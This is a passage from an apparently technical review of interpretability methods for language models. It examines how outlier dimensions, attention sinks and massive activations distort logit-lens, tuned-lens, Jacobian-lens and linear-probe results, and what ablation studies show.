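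A constant offset from an outlier would produce this kind of bias, but so would any other constant difference between a middle layer and the last one. Outliers also cannot explain every failure of the lens. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers, whereas a constant offset would favour the same words whatever the input.

The direct evidence on outliers comes from Pythia 12B, where Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer. This matrix records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. They compared pairs of layers by the cosine similarity of these matrices, as CKA does with centred Gram matrices. Two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the covariance from that layer on. When they removed those dimensions, the similarity between layers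 declined smoothly with distance.

For example, suppose 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1, and the standard deviations of two of them rise to 100 at some layer. The similarity between the layers just before and after the rise falls from 1 to 0.03, although the other 4,094 dimensions are unchanged. Any two later layers that share the outliers have a similarity above 0.999, even if their other dimensions have nothing in common.

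The change was real but gradual, and the two outlier dimensions made it look sudden. Belrose and colleagues also found that the covariance often shifts sharply at the final layer. Removing outliers would therefore improve the logit lens but not make it reliable in early layers, where the remaining dimensions also differ from the final-layer representations that the output matrix was trained to decode. The 4 to 5 bits of bias and the two outlier dimensions were found in different models, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the bias outliers cause.

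### What a learned map corrects

The tuned lens inserts a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained each pair to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction. Training started from the identity map and took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The resulting predictions had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens's.

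The map can correct for an outlier in two ways. Suppose a dimension averages 1,000 over all tokens with a standard deviation of 50. If $b_\ell$ subtracts the average, the root mean square in the earlier example falls from 15.7 to about 1.3. If $A_\ell$ also sets that dimension's column to zero, this removes the remaining variation and any information it carried. A spike at the first token only is harder to correct, because $b_\ell$ is the same for every token. Subtracting 1,000 would fix the first token but give all the others an outlier of −1,000, so only $A_\ell$ can help.

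A tuned lens trained on one layer works better on another when the two layers' covariances are more similar. In Pythia 12B, the rank correlation between this similarity and the increase in loss was −0.78. Belrose and colleagues found that the loss rose more when they moved a lens from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them than when they moved a lens the other way. These lenses probably rely on the outliers, or subtract an average value that the other layers lack, because a lens that had learned to ignore those dimensions should have transferred well to layers without them.

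### Whether the map adds something of its own

A trained map, like a classifier trained on correct answers, may extract information from a hidden state that the model doesn't use at that depth. Belrose and colleagues reply that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final predictions, so training doesn't reward it for extracting information that those predictions don't reflect. This answers only part of the objection, because the map could still compute at layer 10 what the model itself computes at layer 25, making the prediction appear too early.

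They also tested whether the lens and the model depend on the same directions. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each from the model's hidden states. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model also uses. It does not show that this information already represents a particular next word at layer 18, because later layers may turn it into one.

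Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found signs of such anticipation in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built six sets of prompts that required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For one prompt, the intermediate steps were "color" and "Mars" and the answer was "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the network's depth onwards. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments below 58% depth. Across all six sets, the tuned lens recovered the intermediate concepts less often than the logit lens did.

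In the first third of the network, the learned matrix was effectively the identity, and the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens only because of $b_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at those depths. A constant vector can lower perplexity by favouring common words, even if the hidden state contributes nothing. So $b_\ell$ could correct an outlier, but it can also make the model appear to have formed an early prediction. Decoding $b_\ell$ with the hidden state set to zero would show how much of the improvement is independent of the text.

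### The Jacobian lens and cancelled spikes

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as an alternative that does not train on predictions. It asks how a small change to a hidden state would change the final hidden states at the same token and all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the answer for each pair of positions $t$ and $t'$, and the lens averages these matrices over positions and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens:

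$$J_\ell = \underset{t,\ t'\ge t,\ \text{texts}}{\text{mean}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. The J-lens did better on the intermediate concepts than the logit lens and the tuned lens in all six sets of prompts. At most layers, it was the worst of the three at matching the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the lens is not meant to anticipate the output.

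The J-lens has no constant term, so it cannot subtract an outlier's average. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, provide the mathematics for seeing what this implies. They show that the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit from $h_\ell$ to the final hidden states,

$$\mathrm{mean}[J] = \mathrm{Cov}(h_{\text{final}}, h_\ell)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_\ell)^{-1},$$

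if the hidden states follow a normal distribution. Otherwise the two can differ. In Qwen3-8B, the error from non-normal values was largest in early layers, as was the error from approximating a nonlinear network by a linear map.

Massive activations are far from normally distributed. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, and late blocks bring it to 0 at every token. The final value never varies, so the best linear fit has a slope of 0 and a fitted map would erase the spike. But the derivative is close to 1, because the late blocks add a fixed vector. They would subtract 1,000 even from a spike of 1,001, leaving the extra 1 in the final value. The average Jacobian therefore passes the whole spike to the final normalisation, and the flattening at that token remains.

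Other directions may still outweigh the spike in $J_\ell h_\ell$. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" features, which are directions along which small changes grow through the layers in a similar way at different positions. A spike that the layers only pass along does not grow, so it could make up a smaller share of $J_\ell h_\ell$ than of $h_\ell$.

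### Sink positions in the average Jacobian

Sink tokens can also affect the lens at ordinary tokens if their unusual Jacobians distort the average. Gurnee and colleagues found that Jacobians from different positions and texts sometimes vary so widely that the method of averaging could matter. They tried leaving out the first few positions, positions whose hidden states have unusually large norms, and texts with unusually large Jacobians. They also tried replacing the mean over texts with a median. The results were fairly consistent across these choices, which suggests that sinks do not seriously distort the average in Sonnet 4.5. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the code published by Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless skips the first 16 positions of each text because these act as attention sinks with atypical statistics.

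Yan and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. They measured each pair of positions by the squared size of its Jacobian and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. In Qwen3-8B, keeping only the top 20% of pairs raised the average number of places where the lens revealed an intermediate concept from 18.7 to 22.1 across six tasks, while keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5.

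Some of the strongest pairs involved a single position that influenced many later ones or was influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues interpret such positions as carriers of concepts if they are stable across prompts and fall on interpretable tokens. A sink at the first token would also be stable across prompts, so repeating the analysis without sink tokens would help distinguish concept carriers from sinks.

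The J++-lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refinement of the J-lens, handles unusual positions more flexibly. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the averages with positive or negative weights. It also changes how derivatives pass through the normalisations, to keep noise from building up. Sink tokens would probably form their own cluster, because their hidden states are very long and nearly identical, and the fit could then give that cluster little weight. But the method chooses the weights by how well the lens reveals known intermediate steps in practice tasks, so it is less independent of training on answers than the J-lens.

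### Depth claims to check again at ordinary tokens

Claims that a prediction forms suddenly near the output are the most vulnerable to these distortions, especially if they rest on probabilities, entropy or perplexity. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that several models improved most in the last phase, when massive activations also fade. Leaving out the first token and the affected delimiters would show whether massive activations contribute to this improvement. In models with outlier dimensions at all tokens, the analyst would also need to set those dimensions to their average final-layer values before decoding. A late improvement that remains after both changes is unlikely to come from outliers.

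Flattening does not change prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top word no longer changes, but a fixed push can. Belrose and colleagues assumed that difficult questions take more layers and more training, so they compared prediction depth in Pythia 12B with how late in training the model settled on its answer to each question. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same, the rank correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. An analyst could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which questions need more layers, depending on the lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks. It is not known whether the outlier dimensions are responsible, but decoding without them could help to answer this.

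In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) gave GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B pairs of sentences that used a word such as "bank" in two senses. They decoded the word's hidden state at every layer. The cosine distance between the two hidden states peaked in the middle layers, while the KL divergence between the decoded predictions peaked in the final ones. They conclude that the distinction between senses persists but shows up more and more in the predictions and less and less in the geometry of the hidden states.

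Both curves need checking, because rogue dimensions can lower the cosine distance in late layers and cancelling an outlier would raise the KL divergence at the same depth. The paper also describes multiplying by the output matrix but doesn't mention the final normalisation. If the calculation omitted that step, the logits would grow with the norm of the hidden state, and a fivefold increase in norm could raise a small divergence about 25-fold without any change in direction. In the two larger models, some late predictions were so close to certain that the divergence was no longer finite, which is consistent with overly large logits.

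Scott and colleagues also copied hidden states from one sentence into the other and found that late-layer states determine the output. This test does not depend on the lens, but copying a whole hidden state just before the output transfers the prediction almost automatically, so the result cannot show at which depth the distinction arose.

Small differences between lenses in the depth at which an answer appears also need careful interpretation. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that answers in Gemma-3-4B become readable a layer or two earlier with the J-lens than with the logit lens. The two lenses' directions for the same word are almost unrelated in early layers, with a mean cosine of 0.06 at layer 8, and become similar only near the top, where it reaches 0.79 at layer 33. In some early layers, the J-lens returned web-formatting markers instead of words. Zahedi and colleagues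 link this to words with many meanings, whose effects vary with context and partly cancel in the average Jacobian. A constant contribution from an outlier dimension could also favour the same few markers, and comparing the readouts with and without the largest dimensions would test this.

Even a correct decoding shows only the depth at which a word becomes readable, not whether the model uses it. Zahedi and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city. The state or country was readable both at the city's token and at the answer position. Replacing it with another state or country at the city's token could change the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use the copy at the answer position.

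## Linear probes and pooled representations

A linear probe learns a separate readout for each layer, unlike the logit lens. An analyst collects hidden states for texts with known labels, such as positive and negative reviews, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an intercept $b$ so that the score $w^\top h + b$ separates the labels. A probe curve plots accuracy on new texts against layer number. Analysts usually take a rise in the curve to mark the depth at which the model forms a concept, and a late fall to mark a loss of information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues made a claim of this kind when they reported a mid-depth peak.

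As with the lenses, a probe's high accuracy does not prove that the model uses the information. Naseem (2026) also points out this limit in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found an extreme case in Qwen3-8B. Probes recovered the number of items mentioned in a prompt almost perfectly at every depth, explaining 97.7% of the variance at layer 0, 99.7% at layer 3 and 99.2% at layer 35, but the model chose the correct digit in only 13.7% of cases.

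Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because the layer may lack the information or the probe may have failed to find it. Outliers can make a probe fail at some depths and succeed at others, so accuracy can change across layers even if the information stays the same.

### How a weight penalty favours large dimensions

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions and many probing datasets have a few thousand texts or fewer, so a probe can often separate its training examples perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026) explains that logistic regression then has no finite best solution, because scaling up $w$ and $b$ keeps lowering the loss. Analysts therefore often add a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, which favours small weights.

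The penalty depends on the scale of each dimension. If one dimension's values are 1,000 times larger than another's, it needs a weight only a thousandth as large to have the same effect on the score, and it incurs a millionth of the penalty. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a family of probes that makes the effect easy to calculate:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu .$$

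Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the weight of dimension $j$ is proportional to $\Delta\mu_j/(v_j+\lambda)$, where $v_j$ is its within-class variance. Noisy dimensions get small weights when $\lambda = 0$, as they should, but when $\lambda$ is very large the variances have almost no effect and the weights are nearly proportional to $\Delta\mu$.

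Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has two dimensions. In the ordinary one, the class averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, which is enough to classify 84% of texts correctly. In the outlier dimension, the averages are 20 apart but the standard deviation is 100, which is enough to classify only 54% correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a probe that uses both dimensions.

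| Penalty $\lambda$ | Original scales | Standardised dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 77% | 84% |
| 100 | 58% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 84% |

If the second dimension had this large scale only between layers 5 and 30, a probe curve with $\lambda = 100$ would fall from 84% to 58% at layer 5 and recover after layer 30, even though neither dimension had gained or lost information. The opposite error occurs when the outlier dimension carries most of the label information. The penalty then hardly affects that dimension, so the layer looks better than one that holds the same information in dimensions with a small scale.

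Even without outliers, a fixed penalty has a stronger effect in layers with smaller activations. In GPT2-XL, for example, the nearly fivefold growth of norms raises the variances about 25-fold, so the same $\lambda$ becomes about 25 times weaker relative to them. Differences between models can be far larger. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it, so they expressed $\lambda$ as a multiple of this average. That corrects for overall scale but not for a single outlier dimension. If one of 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the others have 1, the average variance is about 245, and a penalty of that size would overwhelm the ordinary dimensions.

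Standardisation also corrected the word similarities described earlier. It gives every dimension the same variance. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardises for this reason before fitting one probe to each of 36 layers with the same penalty. It calculates the means and standard deviations from the training texts alone, so the test texts don't influence the probe. *RAPTOR* does the same and also tunes the penalty on separate validation texts. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier studies trained their probes on raw activations.

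The driving study also points out that standardisation cannot change whether a linear boundary between the classes exists. If accuracy improves after standardisation, the raw probe had missed information that was already there. However, standardisation also enlarges dimensions that contain little except noise. This can lower accuracy when there are few training texts, so the penalty still needs tuning.

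### Probes that stop too early

Many analysts fit probes with gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps. For a squared loss and uncorrelated dimensions, each step multiplies the remaining error in weight $j$ by $1-\eta v_j$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $v_j$ is the variance of dimension $j$. The fit diverges if $\eta$ exceeds $2/v_{\max}$, so the dimension with the largest variance limits the step size for every dimension. With a largest variance of 10,000 and $\eta = 0.0001$, the weight for a dimension of variance 1 has moved only 0.5% of the way to its best value after 50 steps. In the two-dimensional example, an unpenalised probe would be about 56% accurate at that point. An analyst who allows the same number of steps at every layer would find less information at layers with an outlier.

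Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step for each weight separately, so the weights on dimensions with small values train faster. But all weights move by similar amounts at first, which can be too much for a dimension with large values. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trains its probes with Adam for 50 passes through the data, with a step size of 0.01 and no weight penalty. If a dimension has a value of 1,000, one such step in its weight could change the probe's score by 10, enough to take the probe from undecided to more than 99.99% certain. The study reports the first layer with at least 60% accuracy and the layer with the highest accuracy, and poor convergence could shift both. Its comparisons between datasets are safer because it uses the same procedure for all four.

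In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes for different kinds of harmful content average about 90% accuracy, but accuracy drops at layer 2 for every kind, which may reflect such problems. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) drops there too. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the texts, so a badly placed threshold cannot be the whole explanation. Massive activations appear at about this depth in several LLaMA models. However, they persist through the middle layers, while the probes recover immediately after layer 2, so their presence alone would not explain the drop.

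### What a sink token adds to an average

To get one vector per text, analysts often average the hidden states of all tokens, a step known as mean pooling. If $s$ is the hidden state of a sink token and $T$ the number of tokens, the average is

$$\bar h = \frac{s}{T} + z,$$

where $z$ is the contribution of all other tokens. In a 50-token text, a first token of norm 1,000 contributes a vector of norm 20. The 49 others, with norm 10 each, contribute at most 9.8 together, and only 1.4 if they are at right angles to one another.

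The imbalance is smaller in some models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium rises from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, close to ten times the norm of other tokens. At that ratio, the first token of a 50-token text would contribute a vector of norm 72 to the mean. The other 49 tokens together would contribute a vector of norm between 50 and 353, depending on how closely they align.

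A linear probe can ignore the sink completely if $s$ and $T$ are the same for all texts. Its score is

$$w^\top\bar h + b = w^\top z + \left(b + \frac{w^\top s}{T}\right),$$

and the bracket is just another constant. If the penalty does not apply to the intercept, the best fit has the same $w$ and the same accuracy with or without the sink, because $b$ can offset the extra term. Cosine similarity has no intercept to do this. With a shared vector of norm 20, two texts with completely unrelated contributions of norm 1.4, both at right angles to $s$, have a cosine of 0.995.

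The sink's contribution does vary between texts of different lengths. If the first token has norm 1,000, its contribution to the average has norm 40 in a 25-token text and 10 in a 100-token text, so the average encodes text length along the direction of $s$. If positive reviews are usually longer than negative ones, a probe can partly classify them by length. This signal is strongest while the massive activations are present, so accuracy could rise in an early layer and fall near the output, as in a genuine mid-depth peak. Training a probe on text length alone would show how much of the accuracy length could explain.

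The sink vector may also vary between texts. In a left-to-right model, a BOS token at the start has the same hidden state in every text, but other tokens can become the sink too. When *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* swapped the BOS token of LLaMA2-7B with the token at position 16, the sink rate at the first position fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. The hidden state of such a sink may retain some trace of which word it is. Variation that is small relative to a massive activation can still affect an average. If the standard deviation of 141 in LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation came from the first token, it would add about 2.8 to the spread of 50-token averages, twice the 1.4 that unrelated ordinary tokens contribute.

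Leaving out the BOS token helps more in Gemma-3. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found that this made the model's massive activations much smaller, but it also made its predictions worse, so the analyst would be probing a model in an unusual state.

Averaging also changes how sinks affect CKA. Centring removes the sink's contribution $s/T$ if all texts have the same length $T$. If lengths vary, every layer with a large sink contains the same length signal, which pushes the CKA scores between these layers towards 1. The same problem affects the averaged vectors in Usama and Jung's survey, unless all their texts were equally long.

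In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers, using representations averaged over texts of 64 to 256 tokens. The CKA between the two models was only 0.314 at layer 5, but 0.790 between their last layers. They conclude that the smaller model compresses the larger one's processing into fewer steps. However, layer 5 is the last layer of DistilGPT-2 but a middle layer of GPT-2, where the first token's vector still has a very large norm. If DistilGPT-2 shrinks that vector before the output, the length signal would be strong in only one of the two layers, which could partly explain the low score. Repeating the comparison without the first token would test this.

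### Choosing which token to read

Reading only the last token usually avoids the sink. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measures how much hidden-state norms vary at 75% of model depth. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% |
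| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% |

They attribute the high values for all tokens mostly to the sink positions at the start of the prompt. But using only the last token does not always avoid massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop also carries them, so in a dataset of single sentences, many texts would end on a token with massive activations.

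Last-token probes can also do better for reasons unrelated to sinks. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tested whether hidden states show which multiple-choice option a model recognises as correct, even when instructed to conceal it. In Gemma-2-9B, reading the last token of each option identified the correct one in 85% of cases, compared with 79% for the average of the option's tokens and 53% for its first token. The options come after the start of the prompt, so these averages exclude the first-token sink. The last token probably does best because only its hidden state can depend on the whole option. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) also reports weak results from averaging and suggests that uninformative tokens may dilute the average.

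Averaging the probe's scores gives the same result as averaging the hidden states first, because the average of $w^\top h_t + b$ over tokens equals $w^\top\bar h + b$. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages scores this way, but only over selected tokens. Only the selection can exclude a sink. The study also tests a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. Such a probe could learn to ignore sinks, but a token with a huge hidden state can also receive nearly all the weight. In the SimpleStories experiments, learned softmax weights often concentrated on a single token.

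### Outlier dimensions that hold the answer

Deleting outlier dimensions to stop them distorting probes could also remove useful information, as Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) show in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing, using four random seeds. In the vector representing each input, they counted a dimension as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average.

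For each model and task, they tried to replace the full classifier with a threshold on a single dimension, the outlier with the highest variance. They calculated that dimension's mean from 500 training examples, tested thresholds up to 50 above and below it in steps of 0.5, and kept the one with the best training accuracy. The table shows average results on validation data.

| Model | Full model | One outlier dimension | Average relative drop |
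|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 2.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 6.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 7.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 11.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 16.3% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% |

The most convincing result is GPT-2's on movie reviews, where one of 768 dimensions achieved 91.7% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the full model and about 50% for chance. However, the averages obscure large differences between tasks. Pythia-410M lost no accuracy on one task but fell from 71.9% to 47.7% on another.

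The dimension with the highest variance is not always the most useful. On a question-answering task, using only the largest outlier dimension cut BERT's performance by about 22%, while using only the fifth largest cut it by 0.56%. Across all dimensions, however, Rudman and colleagues found that those with higher variance tended to perform better.

Because the models were fine-tuned, these results are limited evidence about ordinary language models. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions existed before fine-tuning, but training on the task may have made them encode the answer. This would reconcile the results with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that zeroing the dominant dimensions in the last layer of the original GPT-2 hardly changed its predictions. Rudman and colleagues also tested only small models. They showed that one dimension can be sufficient, but not that it is necessary, so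 other dimensions may hold the same information. For a probe, standardising an outlier dimension is still safer than deleting it, because standardising reduces the dimension's scale without discarding its values.

### Probe curves with and without a correction

No one seems to have published probe results for every layer of a language model with and without standardising the hidden states, or with and without the first token. Several studies from 2026 make parts of these comparisons.

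Dingeto reports the largest effect. In Gemma-3, standardisation raised the share of correctly identified answers from 38.9% to 73.5%, where chance is 25%. The raw readout also did poorly when the model answered honestly, so its low score was due to the method, not to hidden or missing knowledge. The readout follows the mean difference between correct and incorrect options, which corresponds to a very large $\lambda$, so it is especially sensitive to scale. Dingeto gives only one accuracy each for the raw and standardised readouts, so we cannot tell whether the peak moves to a different layer.

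Dingeto plots accuracy by layer for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy starts near the level for questions the model cannot answer, reaches 85% at layer 24 and falls back towards that level near the output. Outliers could contribute to the late fall, but the model was also about to output a wrong answer, which might make the correct one harder to recover. Plotting the curve from both raw and standardised hidden states would help separate these explanations.

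Aparin and Gaintseva compared probe accuracy curves for raw hidden states and for hidden states rescaled to norm 1, in seven models and on four datasets. The curves almost coincided, and the accuracies they list differ by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes given only the norm stayed near chance. The concepts they tested are therefore not stored in the norm of the hidden state. The comparison does not address outlier dimensions, however, because rescaling divides all coordinates by the same number.

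Their results for Gemma-2-9B-it may contain such a distortion. On movie reviews, probes on the model were 71.6% accurate, compared with 88.9% for probes on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The larger model is unlikely to represent sentiment so much less clearly. Unequal scales among its dimensions could explain the gap, given what Dingeto found in Gemma-3.

*What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) measured the effect of standardisation across 325 layers of image networks, but its probes classify the networks' weights, not their hidden states. Standardisation raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average, with gains in 89% of layers. The change had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between layers, so standardisation altered the shape of the layer-by-layer accuracy curves as well as their height.

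Sadeghi and Becker provide some evidence that the mid-depth peak is real. They tested ten depths in three models, reading only the last token and adjusting the penalty to the average variance. In every model, the AUC at 44% of the depth, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's AUC. A first-token sink or a change in overall scale is unlikely to explain this, but single outlier dimensions still might.

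A direct test would need only stored hidden states from every layer and a set of labelled texts whose length does not depend on the label. The analyst would fit all probes to convergence on the same training texts and compare the following pairs of curves.

| Curves to compare | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs with a fixed penalty, and with a penalty tuned at each layer | The fixed penalty suits some layers better than others |
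| Raw and standardised inputs, both with tuned penalties | Unequal scales among dimensions distort the curve |
| Standardised inputs with and without the outlier dimensions | These dimensions hold information that the others lack |
| Averages with and without the spiked tokens | Text length or the sink vector affects the probe |

Deleting the same number of random ordinary dimensions would give a baseline for the third comparison. The models should include LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose massive activations affect only a few tokens, and a Gemma-3 model, in which large dimensions clearly interfere with raw readouts. If the mid-depth peak stays at the same layers after standardisation and without the tokens that have massive activations, outliers did not create it. If it moves or flattens, the uncorrected curve partly reflected the scale of the activations.

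## What changes when outliers are removed from the model

In the comparisons at the end of the last section, the analyst drops a row or column from the stored hidden states and recomputes the measure, which leaves the model unchanged. If the result changes, the outlier affected the measurement, but this doesn't show whether the model depends on the outlier. To test that, researchers alter the outlier while the model is running, so that later layers receive the altered hidden states.

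Leaving a dimension out of the similarity calculation and removing it from the model can give opposite answers about how much it matters. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity hardly affect the predictions. LLaDA-8B fails at maths problems when dimension 3848 is removed, although leaving that dimension out of the calculation changed the similarities between layers only somewhat. A curve recorded in an altered model reflects both the outlier's effect on the measurement and its effect on how the model works. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the spike from LLaMA3 8B, both the entropy valley and the attention sinks disappeared.

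### Deleting outlier dimensions from BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) deleted outlier dimensions from six BERT-family models. They picked dimensions where the learned gain and bias of the normalisation that ends each layer were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers, with looser limits for two of the models. BERT-base has two such dimensions, 308 and 381. Setting their gains and biases to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 weights, less than 0.0001% of the model, and keeps both dimensions at zero in every layer's output.

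The table shows the models' loss when predicting hidden words in Wikipedia text. For comparison, Kovaleva and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen ordinary dimensions and averaged the loss over 1,000 draws.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Full model | Without random dimensions | Without the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
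| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

For RoBERTa, this increase means that perplexity rose from about 7 to about 2,600.

Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on language-understanding tasks and then deleted both outlier dimensions. Scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, compared with at most 1.1 points when they deleted random pairs of dimensions. But when they deleted the outliers before fine-tuning, scores were only 0.7 to 2.9 points below those of the full model. The trained weights had therefore come to rely on these two dimensions, but the tasks did not require them, and four passes through the training data were enough for the model to adapt.

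Setting a dimension to zero removes both its average value and its variation between tokens, so these experiments cannot show which of the two the model needed.

### Zero or the average value

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed massive activations only in the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run normally. In one version they set the activations to zero, and in the other to their averages over 100 texts.

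| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on C4 | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.92% |

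Random guessing would score about 40% on these tasks, so zeroing at most four activations destroyed the 7B model's ability to answer. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations made no difference. The models depend on the massive activations being present, but hardly at all on their small variations from text to text.

Zeroing a spike also changes the scale of the token's other entries after normalization. If the spike has norm 3,000 and the rest of the first token's row has norm 10, removing the spike makes the remaining entries about 300 times larger after RMSNorm. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that such interventions change a token's magnitude and direction at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the damage.

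A result from Raman and colleagues seems to conflict with the table. They zeroed massive values at two points in the feed-forward block of LLaMA3.1-8B and measured perplexity on WikiText. Zeroing them in the block's output raised perplexity from 6.9 to about 21,600, which agrees with Sun, Chen and colleagues. Zeroing them just before the multiplication by $W_{\text{down}}$ raised it only to 7.1, although Raman and colleagues report that this also stops the spikes from forming. If both interventions leave the residual stream without spikes, they should do similar damage.

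One possible explanation is that zeroing an intermediate entry removes everything it would have written, while zeroing the output removes only the largest coordinates and leaves the smaller ones that came with them. Part of the spike may also have survived the earlier intervention. Recording the largest activation and the sink rate after each intervention would help test both explanations. The published values also need checking, because the same perplexity, 1,301,562.25, appears for two different models. Raman and colleagues also tried replacing the values with a mean, and the results at the output were equally bad. But they used the mean of the whole tensor, which is presumably close to zero, so their result does not contradict the harmless replacement in LLaMA2.

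### Models trained without large spikes

A trained model can depend on its spikes even if another model could learn to do without them. In March 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table is defined in the first section.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
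|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, QK variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
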